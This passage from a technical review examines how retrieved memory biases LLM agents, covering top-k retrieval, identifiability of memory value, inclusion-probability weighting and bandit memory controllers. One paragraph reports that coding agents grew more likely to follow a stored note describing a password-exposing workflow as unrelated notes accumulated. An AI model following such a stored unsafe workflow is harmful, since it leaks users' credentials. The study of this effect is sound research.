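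Shuffling the order of past interactions left most of the upward trend intact, so the accumulated content mattered more than its sequence. The comparison between memory systems is harder to interpret because the systems differ in how far back they search, how much they summarize and how much text they add to the prompt. Keeping only recent interactions was safest in this experiment, but it can also exclude what an agent once learned about a rarely used action, and the experiment didn't measure that effect.

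The same paper tested coding agents that keep their memory in plain files. Each agent had already saved a note describing a workflow that exposed passwords. Adding harmless, unrelated notes, up to 20,000 tokens of them, made the agents more likely to follow the unsafe note in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest. Retrieval played no part, so the result suggests that the volume of memory alone can make a model behave less safely.

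### When more memory helps, and when the rule hardly matters

Other agents improve as their stores grow. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) varied the number of past tasks an agent could build its memory from. Test accuracy rose from 37.8 percent with no past tasks to a peak of 52.4 percent, and it didn't fall much with a pool of 1,000 tasks. The agent extracted its own memories and used a learned rule to select among them, so the result doesn't apply to agents that store everything.

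In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) found that the rule for choosing which memories to keep often makes no measurable difference. An agent using gpt-5-mini worked through 100 ALFWorld tasks, retrieving the five most similar past runs each time. One version kept every run, while others kept 50 and deleted either the oldest or those that scored worst on features such as success, age and redundancy.

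| Memory | Ordinary tasks solved, of 100 | Solved with failed runs added, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 88 |
| All runs | 97.5 | 95 |
| Latest 50 runs | 96 | 94 |
| 50 runs, kept by fixed score | 97.5 | 96 |
| 50 runs, kept by tuned score | 96 | 97 |

The first column averages two sets of tasks, and the second covers one. Memory clearly helped on ordinary tasks, but the differences among the rules were well within what chance could produce. Deleting runs at random did about as well, solving 96 tasks in one of the two sets.

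For the second column, Reddy followed every real run with three fake failed runs that had the same task description. The share of retrieved runs that were both successful and relevant fell from 20 to 12 percent for the agent that kept everything and from 16 to 4 percent for the agent that kept the latest 50, but stayed at 17 percent with the tuned score. The fakes matched their tasks so closely that the store with the highest average similarity to the query returned many useless runs. Yet the number of tasks solved barely changed.

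The contrast with Xiong and colleagues' agents probably has several causes. Reddy's agent succeeded at nearly all of its tasks, so an unfiltered store held few failures, whereas the hospital agent's store consisted mostly of wrong answers. Reddy's records also included the outcome of each run, which let the model discount the failures. The agent solved 86 tasks without any memory, so even a perfect rule could have added only 14, and differences between rules would be hard to detect. The result is good evidence that a strong agent can use a simple rule on easy tasks, but it may not hold for tasks on which the agent often fails.

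The content of the store can matter far more than the rule for trimming it. Ferraz and colleagues also tested another small model, Ministral 3-8B, with their fixed bank of expert runs. With four retrieved runs, its success rate on the harder types of ALFWorld task was 65 percent when the bank covered all types and 7 percent when it covered only the easier ones. Top-k retrieval returned four runs in both cases, but the narrower bank had no runs of the harder types to retrieve.

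In another test, models trained to use retrieved runs tried a task again after seeing their own first attempt. On ALFWorld, the second attempts were much more successful, even for Ministral, whose first attempts had all failed. On ScienceWorld, seeing the first attempt made the second one worse. Failures can therefore be useful evidence, but whether a model can learn from them depends on the task and the model's training. The memory bank never changed in the main experiments, so they can't show what happens when an agent's mistakes build up over many rounds.

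### What agents know, and what they never tried

Task success is an indirect measure of an agent's beliefs, since an agent can finish a task while knowing little about its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures task success and knowledge separately. In its method, Task2Quiz, an agent completes a set of tasks in a text game and then answers questions about the game's rooms, objects and locks. If the agent never had a chance to observe a fact, the correct response is that the question can't be answered.

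With each of three models, agents that kept their full history in the prompt had task success rates 7 to 22 percentage points higher than agents using the memory systems Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM. Scores on the quiz about the environment were much closer. For GLM-4.6, agents scored 52 percent with the full history and 46 to 52 percent with the memory systems. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, agents scored slightly higher with A-MEM than with the full history. The memory systems therefore reduced task performance more than knowledge of the environment. Because these systems also rewrite and summarize what they store, the comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from retrieval.

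Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude from the types of question that agents got wrong that too little exploration is a larger obstacle than retrieval. With the full history in the prompt, agents were right about the location of objects 63 to 68 percent of the time, but only 28 to 44 percent for hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. An agent has to try opening a box to learn that it is locked, whereas it can learn the box's location just by walking past.

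This is plausible, but the quiz doesn't test it directly. An agent that never tried the box can still score by recognizing that it doesn't know, so a low score may reflect overconfidence or poor recall as well as a lack of exploration. Qwen3-32B had the best quiz scores of the three models despite solving the fewest tasks, perhaps because it saw less, so "I can't know" was the correct answer to more of its questions. A direct test would make some agents explore more while leaving their memory unchanged.

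An experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II comes closer to such a test. Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, built an agent that retrieves moves from five games, all won by a scripted player. From time to time, a language model also proposes new moves, which the agent uses when it finds none in memory. With GPT-4o-mini, removing this step cut wins from 27 to 24 in 40 games against one opponent, and from 12 to 7 against a stronger one. Both differences could be due to chance, but they are in the direction the theory predicts for an agent that sees only past successes. As with the hot stove effect, an agent that only copies moves from past wins may never find out that another action is better.

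None of these experiments measures how many different actions an agent tries as its memory grows, which would be the most direct test of whether retrieval narrows its behavior. Experience-following suggests that it might, because an agent that repeats the action from its closest-matching memory is less likely to try a new one.

### Top-k retrieval against a random sample

None of the experiments above compares top-k retrieval with a uniform subsample of the same size, which would isolate the effect of biased selection. Reddy's random deletion comes close, but the agent still retrieved the five most similar of the surviving runs. Random deletion also favors recent runs, because older ones go through more rounds of deletion. If the memory holds 50 runs and the agent does 100 tasks, each of the first 50 runs has about a 37 percent chance of surviving to the end, and the newest has a 98 percent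 chance.

Behnam includes a rule for estimating the value of individual memories. In 10 or 30 percent of retrievals, the rule replaces the top-k set with a random set of the same size, drawn from the whole store. A system that already logs its retrievals could use the same rule to compare the agent's choices after top-k and random retrievals.

Some designers balance the outcomes in the retrieved sample. The game-playing agent in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) retrieves eight past positions similar to the current one, about half from successes and half from the rest, because the eight most similar might all come from lost games. The model can then compare successes with other outcomes, but it cannot tell from the sample how often each occurs. If players win from similar positions only 10 percent of the time, the prompt still contains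 about four wins in eight. Like the filter that kept a quarter of the failures, this rule should preserve the ranking of the moves on average but would mislead an agent that has to decide whether to resign.

If top-k were compared with a plain random sample, most of the randomly drawn entries would be irrelevant. ALFWorld has six types of task, so if they were equally common, five random runs would include none of the current type 40 percent of the time. Top-k would then win on relevance even if its selection were badly biased. A fairer test would first narrow the store to runs from similar situations, using only the description of the situation, and then compare the top five by the usual score with five drawn at random from that group.

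## What retrieval logs reveal, and how the bias can be corrected

Many agents already log which memories they retrieved for each task and whether the task succeeded. MemRL and similar systems use such records to score memories, and developers can use them to decide what to delete. Behnam shows that if an agent retrieves the same number of memories every time, no one can determine from its log how much any one memory contributes to success, however long the log is.

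### Four memories and six tasks

In the simplest version of Behnam's model, an agent has a baseline chance of success with no memories in the prompt, and each memory it retrieves adds to or subtracts from that chance. The example has a store of four memories and a log of six tasks, one for each pair of memories. Suppose the agent repeats these tasks so often that we know the success rate for every pair exactly. The table gives three explanations that fit such results equally well.

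| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Memory 1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Memory 2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Memory 3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Memory 4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Success with memories 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Success with memories 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Memory 4 helps in the first explanation, has no effect in the second and does harm in the third. All three explanations predict the same success rates for all six pairs because every prompt contains exactly two memories. We can add the same amount to every memory's contribution, subtract twice that amount from the baseline, and get the same success rates. With k memories per prompt, we subtract k times the amount. Data from more tasks can't distinguish between the explanations, because each new prompt also contains k memories.

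Memory 1 still contributes 0.3 more than memory 4 in all three explanations, so an agent that must always retrieve two memories can use the log to tell which to prefer. It can't tell whether it would do better with one memory or none. Behnam adds one task with a single memory and one with three, and the log then determines all four contributions.

The theorem also covers memories that interact, as when a stored fix works only alongside a note on where to apply it. In that case, Behnam measures a memory's value by its Shapley value, the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the memories could join the prompt. If up to d memories can interact, the log must include at least d + 1 different retrieval sizes to determine every effect. Standard regression software returns a number for every memory, without warning when the data don't determine it.

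### The audit and the remedy

Behnam ran fourteen memory benchmarks at several retrieval sizes each, for 55 configurations. None of the 55 logs was enough to determine the value of any individual memory. The fixed retrieval size alone was enough to cause this in every configuration, and most of the benchmarks also give each question, document or conversation its own separate memories. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, each question appears once, with about ten paragraphs, so the log could determine at most one value per question even if the retrieval size varied.

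The audit covers benchmarks, and logs from deployed agents may contain more information. For example, a system that retrieves every entry above a similarity threshold already varies how many entries it retrieves. But this variation may not be enough, because when a system takes the top 3, 5 or 8 entries of the same ranking, the larger sets contain the smaller ones. Behnam tried these three sizes on a version of HotpotQA in which all questions share one store, and the log was enough to determine the value of only 0.1 percent of memories.

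Behnam's proposed method, LEDGER, also draws the retrieval size from 3, 5 and 8. It then fills about 40 percent of the places with the least often retrieved of the 20 most similar memories, and the rest with the most similar ones. In a test with 300 questions, each asked 24 times, this raised the number of memories with determined values, as a fraction of all 2,971, from 0.001 to 0.797. Accuracy on 1,600 other questions fell by 2.6 percentage points.

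The effect on accuracy depends on how well ordinary retrieval works. On HotpotQA, top-k retrieval already found 93 percent of the paragraphs that held evidence, so replacing some of its choices often removed a good one. On LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, top-k found only 24 percent, and LEDGER raised accuracy by 2.7 points. However, LEDGER determined only 32 percent of the values in two LoCoMo conversations, which was still more than the 19 percent top-k determined.

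Even a determined value may not measure a memory's effect. A retrieval system matches memories to queries, so a memory about a rare linker error will appear mostly in hard tasks and may look harmful even if it helps. LEDGER's confidence intervals also assume that past outcomes don't influence retrieval, so they don't apply to systems like MemRL that learn from reward. Behnam compared LEDGER's intervals with an older type that allows for such influence. In simulations, LEDGER's intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as a simple textbook interval, while the older type was typically 7 times as wide without interactions and 36 times with them.

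### A useful memory and a representative sample

The values of individual memories don't show how well a retrieved set represents the environment. Suppose the store holds 100 tries of a remedy, 60 of them successful. Removing any one record would barely change what the agent does, so each record has a value close to zero. But a prompt with ten successes would badly mislead the agent about the success rate, while one with six successes and four failures would not, and the records' values can't distinguish the two prompts.

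Selecting memories by their value could even increase the bias. A stored success gives the agent something to copy, whereas one more failure rarely helps with the current task. A system that keeps only the most valuable memories may therefore discard most failures, even though the agent needs them to decide whether to try the remedy or call an engineer.

Checking whether retrieval is representative is in one way easier than estimating a memory's value, because it needs no experiment. If the entries carry outcome labels, the system can compare the success rate among retrieved entries with the rate in the whole store, for the same action and kind of situation. With the filter that keeps every success and a quarter of the failures, successes would make up 86 percent of the retrieved entries but 60 percent of the store. The check can't detect failures that the system never stored or has since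 deleted.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples in which some items were more likely to appear than others. Horvitz and Thompson gave its general form in 1952. If item i has inclusion probability πᵢ and a measured quantity yᵢ, the estimate of the population total is

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, adding over the items in the sample.

An item with a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four when it is selected and zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average, whatever the selection rule favors, as long as every item has some chance of selection and the statistician knows that chance.

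In the filtered build log, each of the 60 successes counts once and each of the 10 retrieved failures counts four times. This gives estimated totals of 60 successes and 40 failures, and a success rate of 0.6.

The corrected figure is less precise than a real count of 100 tries, because the number of failures that pass the filter varies by chance. If 7 had passed, the estimate would be 0.68, and if 13 had passed, it would be 0.54. The estimate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.08. An agent that treated the weighted totals as real counts would get a posterior with a standard deviation of only 0.048, so it would be too confident and posterior sampling would explore too little. Smaller inclusion probabilities make this worse. If each failure had a 1 percent chance of retrieval, each retrieved failure would count as a hundred.

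Strict top-k retrieval rules out this correction because, for a given query and store, it retrieves k entries with probability 1 and all others with probability 0. Giving the retrieved entries a weight of 1 changes nothing, and the others would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined. If the top five entries are all successes, the prompt contains no failures to weight, and it is the same whether the store holds no failures or a thousand. Variation in what different queries retrieve can't replace a random draw, because the queries usually describe different situations.

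### What random slots would buy and cost

A system can give every entry a known, positive chance by filling a few places in the prompt at random. Suppose 100 stored tries match the current situation, 60 of them successes, and the prompt has room for ten. The eight highest-scoring entries are all successes. The system draws the other two at random from the remaining 92, which include 52 successes. Each of those 92 entries has an inclusion probability of 2/92, so it counts as 46 when it appears:

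estimated successes = 8 + 46 × (number of successes in the two random places)

This averages 60 over many prompts, the correct value. In any one prompt it can only be 8, 54 or 100, so two random places give very little information about the success rate in a single task. Averaged over 50 prompts, the estimated rate has a typical error of just under 0.05.

The system would have to keep that average outside the prompt, but a program that can do this can often count all 100 outcomes directly. Random draws are more useful when a language model has to read each entry to judge its outcome and reading the whole store is impractical. They are also needed to measure what a memory contributes, because that depends on what happens when the agent sees it.

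Randomly drawn entries can also bring back evidence about a forgotten action. In an earlier example, an outage pushed every use of pinning out of a greedy agent's window of 50 repairs, and the agent then kept clearing the cache almost indefinitely. Suppose its prompt also included ten repairs drawn at random from the months before the outage. About nine of them would be successful pins, which gives pinning a mean of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for clearing the cache. The agent would soon go back to pinning. Random draws help less with an action the agent has rarely tried. If restarts make up 1 percent of the store, ten random entries include a restart in only about one task in ten. Drawing entries separately for each candidate action would solve this.

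Behnam's experiments on HotpotQA give a rough idea of how much random retrieval lowers accuracy, though none of them put just a few random memories in an otherwise ordinary prompt. One rule sometimes replaced the whole retrieved set with random memories from anywhere in the store. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points when this happened in 10 percent of retrievals, and by 13.3 points at 30 percent. At the lower rate, the log determined no more values than it did under top-k, probably because the rule produced at most about 1,600 different sets, too few to separate 2,971 memories. At the higher rate, the log determined 99 percent of the values.

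Filling only a few places at random should do less harm, because the most relevant memories stay in the prompt. LEDGER is the closest comparison, since it gives one to three places to memories that are still fairly similar to the query. However, it picks those memories by their past retrieval counts, so they don't have a known random chance of being chosen. Drawing them at random from the same 20 candidates would give them one. With three places for the most similar memories and two for random ones, each of the other 17 candidates would have a 12 percent chance. Memories outside the 20 would still have no chance, so the weighted estimate would describe only the 20 candidates.

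### Getting the weights into the model's reasoning

No established method makes a language model apply such weights to the entries in its prompt. Repeating each failure four times is unreliable, because Shao and colleagues found that the strongest current models can discount copies almost perfectly. Writing a weight next to each entry works only if the model uses it, and Sonnet relied on its measurements just as much after being told that they all came from one unrepresentative design.

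The system could instead do the calculation itself and add the result to the prompt, for example, "This remedy worked in about 60 percent of past tries, give or take 8 points." The model would then use the retrieved entries as examples and the calculated rate as evidence. No one has tested whether a model would rely on a stated rate of 60 percent when the prompt is full of successes.

### Learning which way of using memory works

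Several systems from 2026 keep statistics outside the language model, but these statistics are about how to use memory. The systems treat each way of using memory as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, much as Wang and colleagues' agent chose among four ways of using its records.

*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent five retrieval policies, ranging from no memory to full records of past runs. The system keeps a Beta posterior for each policy's average reward and chooses a policy by posterior sampling. From time to time, a language model reviews recent results and tries to explain the failures. If all the policies are doing badly, it can write a new one.

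In one run on a stock portfolio task, the agent lost money in a falling market. According to the review, memories from rising markets were misleading the agent. The language model later added a policy that retrieves only memories from similar market conditions, and the average reward rose from 0.19 to 0.38.

On the portfolio task, the full system reached a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 2.13, compared with 1.68 without the reviews. Chance could easily explain this difference, since each version was run only five times. The evidence is stronger on a support-ticket routing task, where accuracy was 84 percent with the reviews and 71 percent without them.

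The bandit seems to have contributed little. When Xu and colleagues replayed the rewards from training, posterior sampling earned an average of 0.490, the same as using the five policies in turn and less than the 0.523 earned by always using the best single policy. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from the reviews. In a news classification task where the same policy was best throughout, the reviews made no difference, and accuracy was 25 percent with or without them. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues call the reviews "provably no-harm" in such cases, but they support the claim with this experiment rather than a proof.

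MemCon, the system in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, chooses among nine memory operations, including shallow or deep retrieval, a new search with a different query, reuse of a stored plan, deletion and doing nothing. It keeps a table with an estimated reward for each operation in each kind of state, such as when the agent has just repeated an action, and uses the UCB rule to pick an operation.

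Over five runs with GPT-4.1-mini, MemCon succeeded on 67.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 59.7 percent for fixed retrieval from the same kind of store. A gain from 21.2 to 22.4 percent on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, could be due to chance. MemCon also recovered fairly well from bad starting estimates. Reversing the sign of its initial values cut success in the first 30 tasks from 46.7 to 26.7 percent, but success in the remaining tasks was 71.2 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for the normal version.

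*LIMBO* (Sharma, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of memory to the choice. Before each task, it predicts the accuracy and cost of several combinations of memory and computing budget, then picks the best trade-off, with a bonus for uncertainty. On database tasks with Qwen 2.5 7B, it reached 74.4 percent accuracy at 83 percent lower cost than an agent that always read 16 past successes, which reached 74.9 percent. Memory made little difference there, since an agent without it reached 73.0 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, memory raised accuracy from 20.8 to 70.0 percent, and LIMBO reached 66.2 percent at about half the cost. LIMBO stores only successes, so it can't show the agent a past failure, whichever combination it picks.

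*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAM, which learns to estimate how likely each memory is to help with the current task. A small neural network reads the task and a candidate memory, and outputs a Beta distribution for that probability. BEAM draws a value from each distribution and retrieves the memories with the highest values, so a memory that did poorly through bad luck is more likely to be retrieved again than in MemRL.

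BEAM also avoids the problem in Behnam's theorem. After a task, it runs the task again several times, leaving out a different memory each time. A memory gets credit if the agent succeeds with it and fails without it. Leaving out a memory changes the size of the retrieved set, so the results can show what a single memory adds. The method requires tasks that the agent can safely repeat, so it suits mathematics problems but not payments. It can also miss the value of duplicates, because removing one of two copies changes nothing. BEAM partly compensates by giving some credit for overall success.

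The Beta distributions in BEAM aren't true posteriors. The training objective rewards the network for narrower distributions even when there is little evidence, so their width may not reflect the real uncertainty. The paper reports consistent gains on reasoning and coding benchmarks.

Another system chooses whether to use no memory, show past cases, show general guidance, or write new guidance first. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that it raised first-attempt success on a conversation benchmark by up to 20.5 points over the best competing method, though some simpler methods did better on a coding benchmark.

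| System | What it chooses | What its estimates describe |
|---|---|---|
| AEL | A retrieval policy | Average reward under each policy |
| MemCon | A memory operation | Reward of each operation in each kind of state |
| LIMBO | A form of memory and a computing budget | Accuracy and cost of each combination |
| BEAM | Individual memories | Chance that a memory helps with the current task |
| Zhao and colleagues' system | One of four ways to use experience | Reward of each way, given what the search found |

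### Whether a guarantee reaches the agent's actions

These estimates measure how well the agent does when it uses memory in a certain way. They are not posteriors over the environment, and the language model still has to determine which action is best. A regret bound for such a bandit would compare the agent with the same agent using the best available memory option, not with an agent that takes the best actions.

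Even the narrower bound is hard to prove, because the store changes as the agent works, and the reward of each option changes with it. Zhao and colleagues give less weight to older results for this reason, and include a finite-time analysis of how their controller learns. The idealized analysis in *Memory as a Controlled Process* compares each choice only with the best one in the same state, so it ignores how that choice affects the store later. This omission matters most for deletion, whose benefits and harms come later. In a stream of 400 tasks, the version of MemCon that could consolidate and delete memories was 1 point worse than the version that could not over the first 100 tasks, but 8 points better over the last 100.

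Such a bandit only partly corrects the choice between the two build remedies. Suppose the agent always uses the remedy that looks better, and the bandit chooses between a prompt that lists all past successes and a prompt with no memories. The list has 12 successes for clearing the cache and 5 for pinning the library, so an agent that sees it always clears the cache and succeeds half the time. With no memories, the agent picks a remedy at random and succeeds 65 percent of the time. The bandit therefore learns to turn memory off, although always pinning the library would succeed 80 percent of the time.

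When the bandit explores ways of using memory, the tasks it runs without memory also change the store. Each adds an average of 0.4 successful pins and 0.25 successful cache clears. After about 50 such tasks in a row, the list contains more successes for pinning than for clearing the cache, so when the bandit next tries the list, the agent pins the library, which is the better remedy.

This depends on how the model behaves without memories. If its general knowledge favors clearing the cache, it will clear the cache with either prompt and succeed half the time. The bandit's two options are then equally good, so it has no regret even though the agent never tries pinning.
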